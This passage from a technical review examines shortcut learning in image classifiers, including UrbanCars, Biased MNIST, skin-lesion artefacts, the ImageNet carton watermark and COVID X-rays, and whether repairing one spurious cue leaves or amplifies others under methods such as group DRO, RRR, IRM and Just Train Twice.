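2. The network has one shared body, which extracts features, and three final layers. One final layer learns from the original images, one from the images with edited backgrounds and one from the images with edited objects.
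3. A further layer learns to recognise which kind of edit, if any, an image contains. At test time, its output sets how much each of the three final layers contributes to the answer.

The final layers are separate because an edit that disrupts one cue may make another more noticeable, as happened with a watermark in ImageNet photographs. The researchers also block the layer that recognises edits from adjusting the shared body, since it could otherwise train the body to encode the shortcuts.

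The ensemble cut the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and lost less than a point of ordinary accuracy. Reducing the gaps this much required training the shared body on the edited images. When the researchers froze it and trained only the final layers, the gap with both cues misleading was still 43.3 points.

This is good evidence that researchers can repair several shortcuts without making one worse as they fix another. The ensemble doesn't need labels for the background or object in each image, but someone has to specify the types of shortcut and have a way to edit them. Here, Li and colleagues specified exactly the two types they had planted.

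To test what happens when the list of shortcuts is incomplete, Alavi planted eight in photographs of cats and dogs and used exact edits to repair four. The network evidently still relied on the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images in which only unrepaired shortcuts misled. It was significantly lower than before for 11 of the 15 possible combinations of misleading shortcuts, and higher for none.

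### Seven shortcuts in Biased MNIST

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan planted seven shortcuts at once in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021), which predates UrbanCars. Each image in their dataset, Biased MNIST, has a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. The shortcuts are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells.

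Each cue has ten possible values, one assigned to each digit, so a 1 might be green. In training, each cue takes the digit's assigned value 70% of the time and one of the other nine values the rest of the time. In the test images, the cues carry no information about the digit. All seven cues agree with the digit in only about 8% of training images (0.7⁷), whereas both cues agree in 90% of UrbanCars images. This gives a network many more examples of each cue failing than UrbanCars does.

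Shrestha and colleagues tested five methods that use cue labels, providing labels for one cue at a time. For each cue, they measured the gap in accuracy between images where the cue took its assigned value and the rest. The gap was larger when the cue was unlabelled than when it was labelled, except for digit position, which the network hardly used. Group DRO, upweighting (which divides each image's loss by the size of its group) and a third method reduced the gap for the labelled cue but left large gaps for the unlabelled ones. The remaining two methods did about equally badly on labelled and unlabelled cues.

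None of the five methods improved overall accuracy on the test images. Standard training scored 42.0%, while group DRO averaged 27.2%, upweighting 30.1% and the others between 38.7% and 40.6%. This is strong evidence that the hidden shortcuts persisted, but weaker evidence that the methods amplified them, because accuracy could also have fallen if the networks became worse at recognising digits.

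Shrestha and colleagues labelled more of the cues, in order of how heavily standard training relied on each, until the methods had labels for all seven. All five methods still performed worse than standard training, which suggests that hidden cues were not the whole problem. Group DRO and two others got worse as more cues were labelled, while upweighting and one adversarial method did not.

The likely explanation is the number of groups. Ten digits and one labelled cue make 100 groups, two cues make 1,000, and seven make 100 million. The original MNIST collection has only 60,000 training images, so with seven cues almost every group is empty and many of the rest hold a single image. Upweighting gives a group of one image as much total influence as a group of a thousand, so the model's training depends on a few unusual examples.

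The same study has other evidence for this explanation. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour and gender define only four groups, and three of the five methods beat standard training by about 7 or 8 points. On a set of questions about photographs, group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups, compared with 44.8% for standard training, but only 10.8% with 115 groups. It scored 19.4% with 133,328 groups, so the number of groups is not the only factor, and what each label represents probably matters too.

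The results also depend on the network and the strength of the cues. *Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) used a later version of Biased MNIST with a slightly different set of seven cues. With standard training, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 94.5% when each cue agreed with the digit 75% of the time, so seven shortcuts did little harm. At 95% agreement, its accuracy fell to 53.9%. The same type of network scored only 33.7% when trained from scratch.

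The researchers then froze the network they had trained from scratch and fitted simple classifiers to its internal features. At the deepest level they tested, six of the seven cues were easier to recover than the digit, even though the network had been trained only to recognise digits. Removing one of these six cues completely would still have left five that were easier to recover than the digit.

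### What later benchmarks changed

Later tests on UrbanCars gave consistent results for some methods but not for group DRO. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 repair methods. Domain Independent training again did well, with 86.1% accuracy in the worst of the eight groups. Group DRO reached 20.0%, the lowest of the 12, and its results varied widely between runs. Alavi rebuilt the dataset in 2026 and found 80.5% for group DRO, compared with 20.0% for standard training.

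Sarridis and colleagues attribute group DRO's failure to the presence of two shortcuts. But in their tests it also came second to last on two datasets with one shortcut each, Waterbirds (66.4%) and CelebA (48.9%). Alavi reported 86.3% and 87.6% on the same datasets. Differences in how the researchers trained and selected their models seem a more likely cause, so the 20.0% result is poor evidence that group DRO can't handle two shortcuts when it has labels for both.

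Alavi's rebuild also suggests that much of the accuracy loss from labelled methods in the original study was avoidable. It stores each image in layers, so the researcher can swap the background or the object exactly while leaving the car unchanged. Training on these edits closed all three gaps and raised worst-group accuracy to 94.1%, compared with 89.0% for Domain Independent training. The car alone must therefore contain enough information to reach at least 94.1%.

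Exact edits have a further advantage when there are more shortcuts, because they can create combinations that the training data lack. In Alavi's cat-and-dog experiment with four shortcuts, each misleading 5% of the time, the expected number of images in which all four mislead is only 0.05 among 8,000 training images (8,000 × 0.05⁴). Group labels can't supply the missing images. Even with labels for every shortcut, group DRO reached only 34.4% accuracy in the worst group, about half the accuracy from retraining on exact edits.

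Another kind of experiment varies which shortcuts the training images contain, without any repair. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories, with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks or both. They then tested the models with these cues randomised. Models trained with only informative backgrounds did worst, those with only informative watermarks did better, and those with both fell in between.

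Adding the watermark, the weaker shortcut, therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the background, the stronger one. This implies that removing the watermark would make the model depend more on the background. Zhao and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and gradient starvation would predict it if the two cues compete. But the researchers compared models trained on different datasets rather than repairing a single model, and a watermark may also affect learning in other ways, such as by covering part of the object.

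Newer methods that target several shortcuts at once still depend on a complete list of those shortcuts. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) train one encoder per labelled cue to detect it, and combine the encoders' outputs with the main network's features while that network learns the task. They then drop the encoders' outputs and fine-tune the main network, penalising sensitivity to the directions that the encoders associated with the cues. They report gains in worst-group accuracy of up to 8% on datasets including digits with two misleading colours. The method needs cue labels only during training, but it needs them for every shortcut it is meant to remove.

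Exact edits are possible only because researchers assembled the images from separate parts. When Alavi used a text-guided image editor instead, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars averaged 72.0%, up from 20.0% but well below the 94.1% from exact edits. The editor rarely damaged the main subject, but it more often failed to change the shortcut. Across the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the type of background.

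## What happened when known shortcuts were removed from models of natural images?

Photographs from hospitals and the web aren't labeled with all the shortcuts they contain, so researchers can rarely track a model's reliance on a second shortcut while they remove its reliance on the first. These photographs therefore provide less conclusive evidence than UrbanCars does, although they cover tasks that people want to automate.

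### Penalising the patch in skin-lesion photographs

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six repair methods in which a person marks parts of the training images as irrelevant or relevant. One of them, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises the model for being sensitive to the irrelevant parts. It trains the model to minimise

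prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d (M_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

Here x_nd is pixel d of training image n, and ŷₙₖ is the model's predicted probability of class k for that image. M_nd is 1 if someone has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if the pixel changed slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ at 10, a marked pixel with a derivative of 0.2 adds 0.4 to the total, while one with a derivative of 0.1 adds 0.1, so the penalty falls mainly on the pixels with the largest effect.

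RRR worked very well on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner whose shade depended on the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. Standard training reached 78.9% accuracy on the test images, while RRR reached 98.8%, the same as a network trained on images without squares. On pictures of clothing with the same kind of square, RRR raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%. A few dozen marked images were enough to overcome the shortcut.

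The researchers then marked the coloured patches in the ISIC skin-lesion photographs as irrelevant. To see whether the network still used the patches, they made attribution maps, which are images showing the parts of an input that contributed to a prediction, according to an explanation method. They made the maps with three such methods (input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME) and measured how much of the patch area each map highlighted.

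| | Standard training | RRR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no patches in the test photographs | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy, patches in all benign test photographs | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Patch area highlighted, input gradients | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Patch area highlighted, Grad-CAM | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Patch area highlighted, LIME | 63.6% | 58.9% |

The penalty halved the highlighted area on the input-gradient maps, which show the quantity it penalises, but changed the other maps less. Accuracy on photographs without patches stayed flat, and none of the other five methods improved it either.

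Friedrich and colleagues excluded patched photographs from the test set behind the 88.4% and 88.1% figures, so patches in the test photographs can't explain the flat result. The second row of the table, which comes from their supplement, uses the same malignant photographs with benign ones that all have patches. With RRR, the difference between the two rows grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points, whereas it should have shrunk if RRR had stopped the network from using patches. The researchers conclude that the network still used the patch to some extent, although patched photographs may also be easier to classify because the lesions in them tend to appear at a smaller scale.

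One reason the model might still rely on the patch is that RRR penalises the response to small changes in the marked pixels, whereas removing a patch is a large change. Suppose a model's score for "benign" is 3t² − 2t³, where t is the visibility of the patch, from 0 (erased) to 1 (fully visible). The slope, 6t − 6t², is zero when the patch is fully visible, so the penalty is zero too, yet erasing the patch would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* proves a related result for a simple family of regression models, and argues that penalties of this kind work reliably only when the model is also very smooth.

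The same paper tested a gradient penalty on ISIC with a smaller network and reported results for each group separately. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. This would be expected if the original network had treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, since without this cue it would call fewer lesions in both groups malignant. Friedrich and colleagues' overall accuracy could hide a similar trade-off. Combining the penalty with training on deliberately altered patches gave a better balance, with 69.6% on benign lesions without patches and 70.4% on cancers, but still missed more cancers than standard training.

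### The dark corners

After penalising the patch, Friedrich and colleagues noticed that an attribution map highlighted the dark corners of a photograph. These appear when the round view of a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument dermatologists use, doesn't fill the frame. They describe the corners as a previously unknown confounder, and they left ISIC out of their remaining experiments because it might contain other confounders too. This made the methods easier to compare, but every remaining test then used data with a single planted shortcut, so a repair could not expose a second one.

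The case only gives reason to suspect that one shortcut replaced another, although people often have it in mind when they describe such a replacement. Friedrich and colleagues did not measure how the corners affected predictions before and after the repair, so the network may have used them just as much before it, or may hardly have used them at all. Different explanation methods also gave contradictory maps of the same network. The flat accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the patch could have survived as a shortcut, gains in one group could have offset losses in another, or the test photographs could have had dark corners too.

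Later work makes it more plausible that dark corners matter. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) grouped attribution maps from a network trained on the 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections. They found that the network often associated melanoma with dark corners, which were much more common in the melanoma photographs than in the benign ones.

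They also built a small dataset in which every melanoma training photograph had dark corners, but the test photographs did not follow this pattern. A standard network recognised only 23.5% of the melanomas in the test set. The researchers then translated the network's features into scores for concepts such as "dark corners" and penalised the final prediction for depending on the dark-corners score, which raised melanoma accuracy to 85.0%. When air pockets were the misleading cue, the same method raised melanoma accuracy only from 55.8% to 60%.

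These experiments show that a network can learn to use dark corners and that a targeted repair can greatly reduce the damage, but not how much a network uses corners when the correlation has its natural strength. Yan and colleagues tested each cue in its own dataset, so they could not see whether removing the corners made the network rely more on rulers or hair.

### What remains when the lesion is covered

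Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove the core feature and see how well a network still predicts. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this with 2,594 ISIC photographs in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then hid the outline under a black rectangle. Finally, they enlarged the rectangle to cover about 70% of a standard image, which hid the size of all but the largest lesions. At each stage, they trained and tested a network on images altered in the same way.

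They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50%. The following year, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images:

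| What the network could see | AUC, original surroundings | AUC, averaged surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Lesion and outline under a rectangle | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Rectangle covering about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% |

With most of the image covered, the network still reached 71.1%. When trained on ISIC and tested on a separate teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, it reached 71.5%, so the useful cues were not confined to one archive. Blank images gave 50%, as expected.

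Bissoto and colleagues compare these results with the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved on whole photographs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on thousands of examples from the same source.

When a rectangle covers the lesion and the surroundings are averaged so that they are the same everywhere, little should distinguish the images except the rectangle's size and position. These cues were apparently enough for an AUC of 59.8%. The other 11.3 points came from the skin and artefacts around the rectangle.

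However, the covered-lesion results show what a network can learn when it has little else to use. A network that can see the lesion might use the surroundings much less. The 4.8-point drop in AUC from averaging the surroundings, shown in the top row, is probably a better guide to their importance in ordinary use. Some of that drop may reflect legitimate use of the surroundings, because the skin around a lesion can be relevant to a diagnosis.

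### Seven artefacts and an attempt to remove them

To find out which cues were responsible, Bissoto and colleagues labelled every image in the ISIC subset and 872 images from the Atlas for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel that doctors put on the skin, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and coloured patches. Dark corners were therefore on a published list two years before Friedrich and colleagues came across them, so although the people making that repair didn't know about this confounder, some others who worked with the photographs did.

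None of the seven artefacts correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The researchers offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that networks combine many weak cues. For example, if seven independent cues each agree with the label 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 71% of the time. The other, which they think more likely, is that the most useful cues are differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see.

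The first explanation holds only if networks can recognise the artefacts. Separate classifiers detected them with AUCs between 85.3% for gel bubbles and 98.2% for rulers and patches. Most artefacts remained fairly easy to detect even with 90% of the image covered.

The researchers then tried to remove all seven artefacts at once with an adversarial method. The network has a shared feature extractor, one classifier for the diagnosis and seven smaller classifiers, each trained to detect one artefact. As the artefact classifiers improve, training reverses the signal they pass back to the extractor, so the extractor learns features that make the artefacts harder to detect.

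For a demanding test, they strengthened the correlations between the artefacts and the diagnosis in the training data, and reversed them in the test data. A network that relies on artefacts should do badly there. They also tested on the Atlas, using both dermatoscope images and ordinary clinical photographs. With a small network, ResNet-18, the AUCs were:

| Training | Reversed test | Atlas, dermatoscope | Atlas, clinical |
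|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Averaged surroundings | 62.4% | 70.5% | not tested |
| Adversarial removal | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

Adversarial removal helped a little on all three tests but left the network's accuracy close to chance on the reversed one. More training data and larger artefact classifiers did not improve it. Averaging the area around the lesion did better on the reversed test, even though it can't remove hair or bubbles lying across the lesion itself.

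This is good evidence that shortcuts persisted through the repair, but not that unnamed shortcuts did. The feature extractor may have kept information about the seven artefacts despite the adversarial training. The network may also have used other cues that accompanied the artefacts, which would have become misleading in the reversed test too. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed to show that the artefacts no longer affected the predictions. The study also doesn't show amplification, because it didn't measure reliance on an eighth cue.

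### A watermark in ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of web photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 categories. Researchers had used it for about a decade before Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that many of its training images of cartons have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, naming carton factories or people to contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set have the watermark. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall, so the shortcut's effect was visible in the ordinary results.

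Adding a translucent watermark to every validation image lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The watermark's wording did not have to match that in the training images to have this effect.

The carton result is strong evidence of a shortcut, since covering part of a carton should not otherwise make it easier to recognise. But the 26.7-point drop overstates the shortcut's effect on other categories. The network's average probability for "carton" across all images rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were probably not images it mistook for cartons. Some may have occurred because a watermark across the middle of a picture also hides the object.

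To study repairs, Li and colleagues kept the rest of a ResNet-50 fixed and retrained its last layer on altered images. They measured reliance on texture with images repainted in the styles of artworks, and reliance on backgrounds with objects moved onto backgrounds from random categories. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Images used for retraining | Drop with watermark | Rise in carton accuracy with watermark | Drop on repainted images | Drop with random backgrounds |
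|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Altered textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Altered backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Adding watermarks to training images greatly reduced reliance on watermarks but left the gaps from other shortcuts almost unchanged. Training against texture or backgrounds also left the watermark shortcut in place. Anyone who had corrected a network's reliance on texture before 2022 would have had no reason to look for the watermark shortcut. This is the clearest case, in a widely used collection of real photographs, of one shortcut remaining after another was corrected.

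Li and colleagues also count the rise from 30 to 36 as amplification, and suggest that repainting an image can make its watermark more prominent. The explanation is plausible, but the validation set has only 50 images per category, so a rise of six percentage points amounts to three images. The overall drop, measured on all 50,000 images, grew by just half a point after training against texture and shrank slightly after training against backgrounds.

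Training a whole ResNet-50 on repainted images gave a larger but less consistent change. The increase in carton accuracy with a watermark grew from 40 to 52 points, a difference of six carton images. But the drop in overall accuracy with a watermark shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, though from a lower starting accuracy, and the average probability for "carton" rose less than it had under standard training. The evidence for amplification here is weak, much weaker than in UrbanCars.

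Some training methods reduced the watermark shortcut without being designed to target it. When researchers trained the whole network with CutMix, which nearly tripled the background gap on UrbanCars, the drop in accuracy with a watermark shrank from 26.7 to 14.8 points, and the rise in carton accuracy shrank from 40 to 22 points. Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, reduced every gap in the table, but only after they had set it to target watermarks, textures and backgrounds.

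### Larger models with more training data

Li and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on far larger datasets avoid the problem. The comparisons below include standard networks trained only on ImageNet, SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, and CLIP, which was trained to match web images with their captions. All are vision transformers, a different type of network from ResNet-50, and those in the upper two rows are smaller than those in the lower three.

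| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with watermark | Rise in carton accuracy | Drop on repainted images | Drop with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller | 81.1% | 6.7 | 26 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| SWAG, only last layer trained on ImageNet | 81.9% | 7.8 | 18 | 67.3 | 10.4 |
| Standard, larger | 79.7% | 6.1 | 34 | 61.4 | 6.5 |
| SWAG, whole network trained on ImageNet | 88.1% | 3.2 | 20 | 63.5 | 2.9 |
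| CLIP, no training on ImageNet | 76.6% | 4.5 | 12 | 61.3 | 3.7 |

Size and extra data helped with some shortcuts but not others. The smaller SWAG network had almost twice the background gap of the standard network, but it dropped only 19.8 points on drawings, sculptures and other unusual depictions of the same objects, compared with 50.4 for the standard network.

Some of the other increases that Li and colleagues call amplification are artefacts of measuring the drop in accuracy. The larger SWAG network's accuracy drops slightly more on repainted images than the standard network's, but it starts much higher. Subtracting the drops leaves SWAG with 24.6% accuracy on repainted images and the standard network with 18.2%.

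CLIP classified images by choosing the best-matching category name, without any training on ImageNet's labels. Its gap on each shortcut was no larger than the standard network's, but none of the gaps disappeared. Its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points when the image had a watermark, probably because watermarked photographs of cartons are common on the web. Li and colleagues found such photographs in LAION, a public collection of web images that other researchers have used to train versions of CLIP.

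These larger models were trained on different data from the standard networks, and often in a different way, rather than being repaired versions of them. The results therefore can't establish that reducing one shortcut caused another to grow. They do show that a model can improve on one shortcut while doing worse on another, and that scale alone had not removed the watermark shortcut from the models of that time.

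### Several shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Their positive and negative images often came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital system. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia.

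Simpler networks did no better. Counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19, as judged by a radiologist, did not help either, which suggests that the main problem was not a difference in how the two collections defined the disease.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This shifted the predictions towards the diagnosis each marker usually accompanied, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, a position more typical of the positive source, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

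The networks used at least two separate shortcuts, side markers and the patient's position. A developer who painted over the markers would still have to deal with positioning. The study didn't test any repairs, so it shows that a medical model can use several shortcuts at once, but not what happens to one when another is removed.

Collecting the images more carefully reduced some differences but not all. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset with positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region, and networks trained on it still did much worse on outside data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to detect specific differences, such as those in sharpness and contrast. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three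 datasets that medical professionals had curated. This rules out these two shortcuts in the curated data, but the data may contain others.

Testing at another hospital may also miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. Patient positioning carried over between DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the performance that remained in the outside test. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning is a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

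### Cues that people cannot see

Bissoto and colleagues had suspected that differences in equipment might matter even when nobody can see them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found such cues in everyday photographs. Camera settings, compression and resizing leave faint traces in the pixels, and these traces correlate with what the photograph shows. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

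The researchers tested whether networks use such traces by recompressing ImageNet's training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each category and varied how often the images in that category received it. The stronger this correlation was, the more the compression settings interfered with the network's ability to group images by subject. When the correlation was strong, accuracy on the original validation images also fell.

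The network also became better at detecting other traces, including those of resizing and the make of the camera, although the researchers had planted only the compression settings. It had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

Fixes for one trace likewise reduced sensitivity to others. In one fix, the researchers added a single layer to an existing network and trained it adversarially so that a classifier could no longer recognise the JPEG settings from its output. This also made the networks less sensitive to the other traces, while accuracy on the original task stayed the same or rose slightly. Training networks from the start on blurred and colour-altered images also reduced sensitivity to both processing and camera traces.

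Stojnić and colleagues say their result contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that reducing one shortcut amplifies others. It does contradict any claim that this always happens, but the two results are compatible if the effect of a repair depends on how the cues are related. Compression and resizing both alter fine pixel detail, so a repair that suppresses this detail weakens both cues. A car's background and the object beside it have much less in common, so a repair to one can leave the model able to use the other.

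Stojnić and colleagues did not measure whether their repaired networks relied more on visible shortcuts such as backgrounds, but there is some indirect evidence against a large increase. A ResNet-50 trained with the extra blurring and colour changes improved from 34.5% to 37.7% on unusual depictions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches, where ordinary backgrounds and textures are often missing. But those changes also alter visible colour and texture, so the improvement may not come from removing the camera's traces.

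## Can training remove shortcuts that nobody has named?

Most of the repairs described so far needed someone to label, edit or penalise a particular cue. A method that worked without a list of cues would also deal with shortcuts that nobody has named. Researchers have proposed several such methods, and some do well on benchmarks with one shortcut. But none can work from inputs and labels alone, because two situations with different spurious features can produce the same data.

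### One dataset, two possible worlds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with handwritten digits that vary in shape (0 or 1) and colour (red or green). Half of the images come from each of two environments, meaning settings in which people collect data, such as two hospitals. There are two possible worlds:

- In the shape world, the shape determines the label, apart from some noise, and agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
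- In the colour world, the colour determines the label and agrees with it 85% of the time in both environments. The shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Lin and colleagues count a feature as invariant if it directly causes the label, since that relationship survives changes elsewhere. Colour is therefore spurious in the shape world, and shape is spurious in the colour world. But if nobody recorded which environment each image came from, the worlds look identical. In both, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time overall and colour 85%, and the combinations match too:

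| Features that agree with the label | Share of images in either world |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

A training method would produce the same model in either world, apart from random variation, and more images of the same kind wouldn't help. A model that relies on colour will fail in the shape world once the colours change, and one that relies on shape will fail in the colour world.

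Theorem 1 in *ZIN* shows that whenever the spurious features correlate with the label, some other process would generate the same inputs and labels while making at least one of those features invariant.

Lin and colleagues also trained networks on images from each world, then tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Learning from Failure, EIIL and IRM are repair methods explained below.

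| Method | Uses environment labels | Accuracy, shape world | Accuracy, colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without environment labels failed in one of the worlds. Standard training did well in the colour world only because colour happened to be the stronger cue.

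Under the theorem, a method can remove unnamed shortcuts only if it uses something besides inputs and labels, either extra information about where the data came from or an assumption about how shortcuts differ from core features.

### How many environments are enough?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced IRM, a training method that requires labels showing which environment each example came from but doesn't require anyone to name a cue. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In the shape world, a model that follows colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. A model that follows shape should be 75% confident in both. IRM therefore favours shape, even though colour predicts the label better.

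In practice, training minimises the average over environments of

R_e + λ‖∇R_e‖²,

where R_e is the average error in environment e, and the gradient ∇R_e measures how that error would change if the final classifier's weights changed slightly. The gradient is zero when the classifier is already the best one for that environment.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this takes. In their model, the label shifts each core feature by the same amount everywhere, but shifts the spurious features by amounts that depend on the environment. The noise is normally distributed and training data are unlimited. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution uses only the core features if and only if

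E > d_e,

where E is the number of training environments and d_e is the number of spurious dimensions. (The environments must also differ in more than a degenerate way, which they almost always would.)

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can keep spurious features when the training data come from too few environments. Suppose scans from two hospitals contain two spurious features, equally noisy at both. A positive diagnosis shifts the features by 2 and 1 units at one hospital, and by 1 and 2 units at the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum shifts by 3 at both hospitals, so it passes IRM's test for a core feature. Using the sum also lowers the training error, so IRM selects this solution over the correct one. Adding a third hospital where both features shift by 2 would reveal that the sum is unstable, because it would shift by 4 there.

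Each separate shortcut adds at least one spurious dimension, so in this model a dataset with seven shortcuts would need at least eight environments. Developers can't check that they have enough environments, because they don't know how many unnamed shortcuts there are.

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, the original IRM paper, has a more demanding theorem, in which the required number of environments grows with the number of parameters in the learned representation. The paper calls this requirement pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in experiments. The coloured digits in those experiments have just one spurious feature, so two environments should also be enough under Rosenfeld and colleagues' rule.

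Having more than two labels can reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) describes a different method that needs d/k + 1 environments for d spurious dimensions and k labels, with d/k rounded up. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten labels, the method needs 11 environments instead of 101.

The guarantee disappears when the input mixes the features non-linearly, as images do. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that ignores the spurious features on inputs close to the training data but uses them everywhere else. With 400 spurious dimensions, such a model could behave correctly on all but about four in a million training examples, and IRM's penalty would be close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it would do no better than standard training. This proves that IRM's objective permits such a model, but does not prove that training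 would find one. In practice, IRM has not done well when the data contains many shortcuts. When Shrestha and colleagues used labelled groups as its environments on Biased MNIST, it scored 38.7%, compared with 42.0% for standard training.

If nobody recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues suggest inferring them from other information, such as the date or location of each example. Their method divides the data so that the model's features look as unstable as possible, then trains the model to be stable across the division. The method can only expose shortcuts whose strength varies with the date, location or other recorded information.

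### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

Another group of methods relies on simplicity bias. These methods assume that networks learn shortcuts before core features, so they use a network's early mistakes to identify the examples where shortcuts lead to wrong predictions.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found some support for the assumption. They trained networks on digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time, then tested them on digits with unrelated colours. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour scored almost 100% despite the correlation. The correlation reduced accuracy only when the spurious cue was easier to learn than the feature the network was meant to recognise.

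Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network's loss multiplies each example's usual influence on training by p^q, where p is the probability the network already gives the correct label. With q at 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Training therefore emphasizes examples that are easy for this network, which are mostly those where the shortcut works.

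The other network is the one that developers would use. Training multiplies its loss on each example by

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the losses of the biased network and the main network. Suppose the main network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.99, the weight is about 0.01. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.81. Examples that break the shortcut can therefore count more than fifty times as much as those that fit it.

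When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training examples, this method raised accuracy on digits with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler version, *Just Train Twice* (JTT). They train a standard network for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a new network on data in which those examples are repeated many times. The time is limited because a network trained for long enough might make no mistakes, leaving no examples to repeat. Across four image and text datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO.

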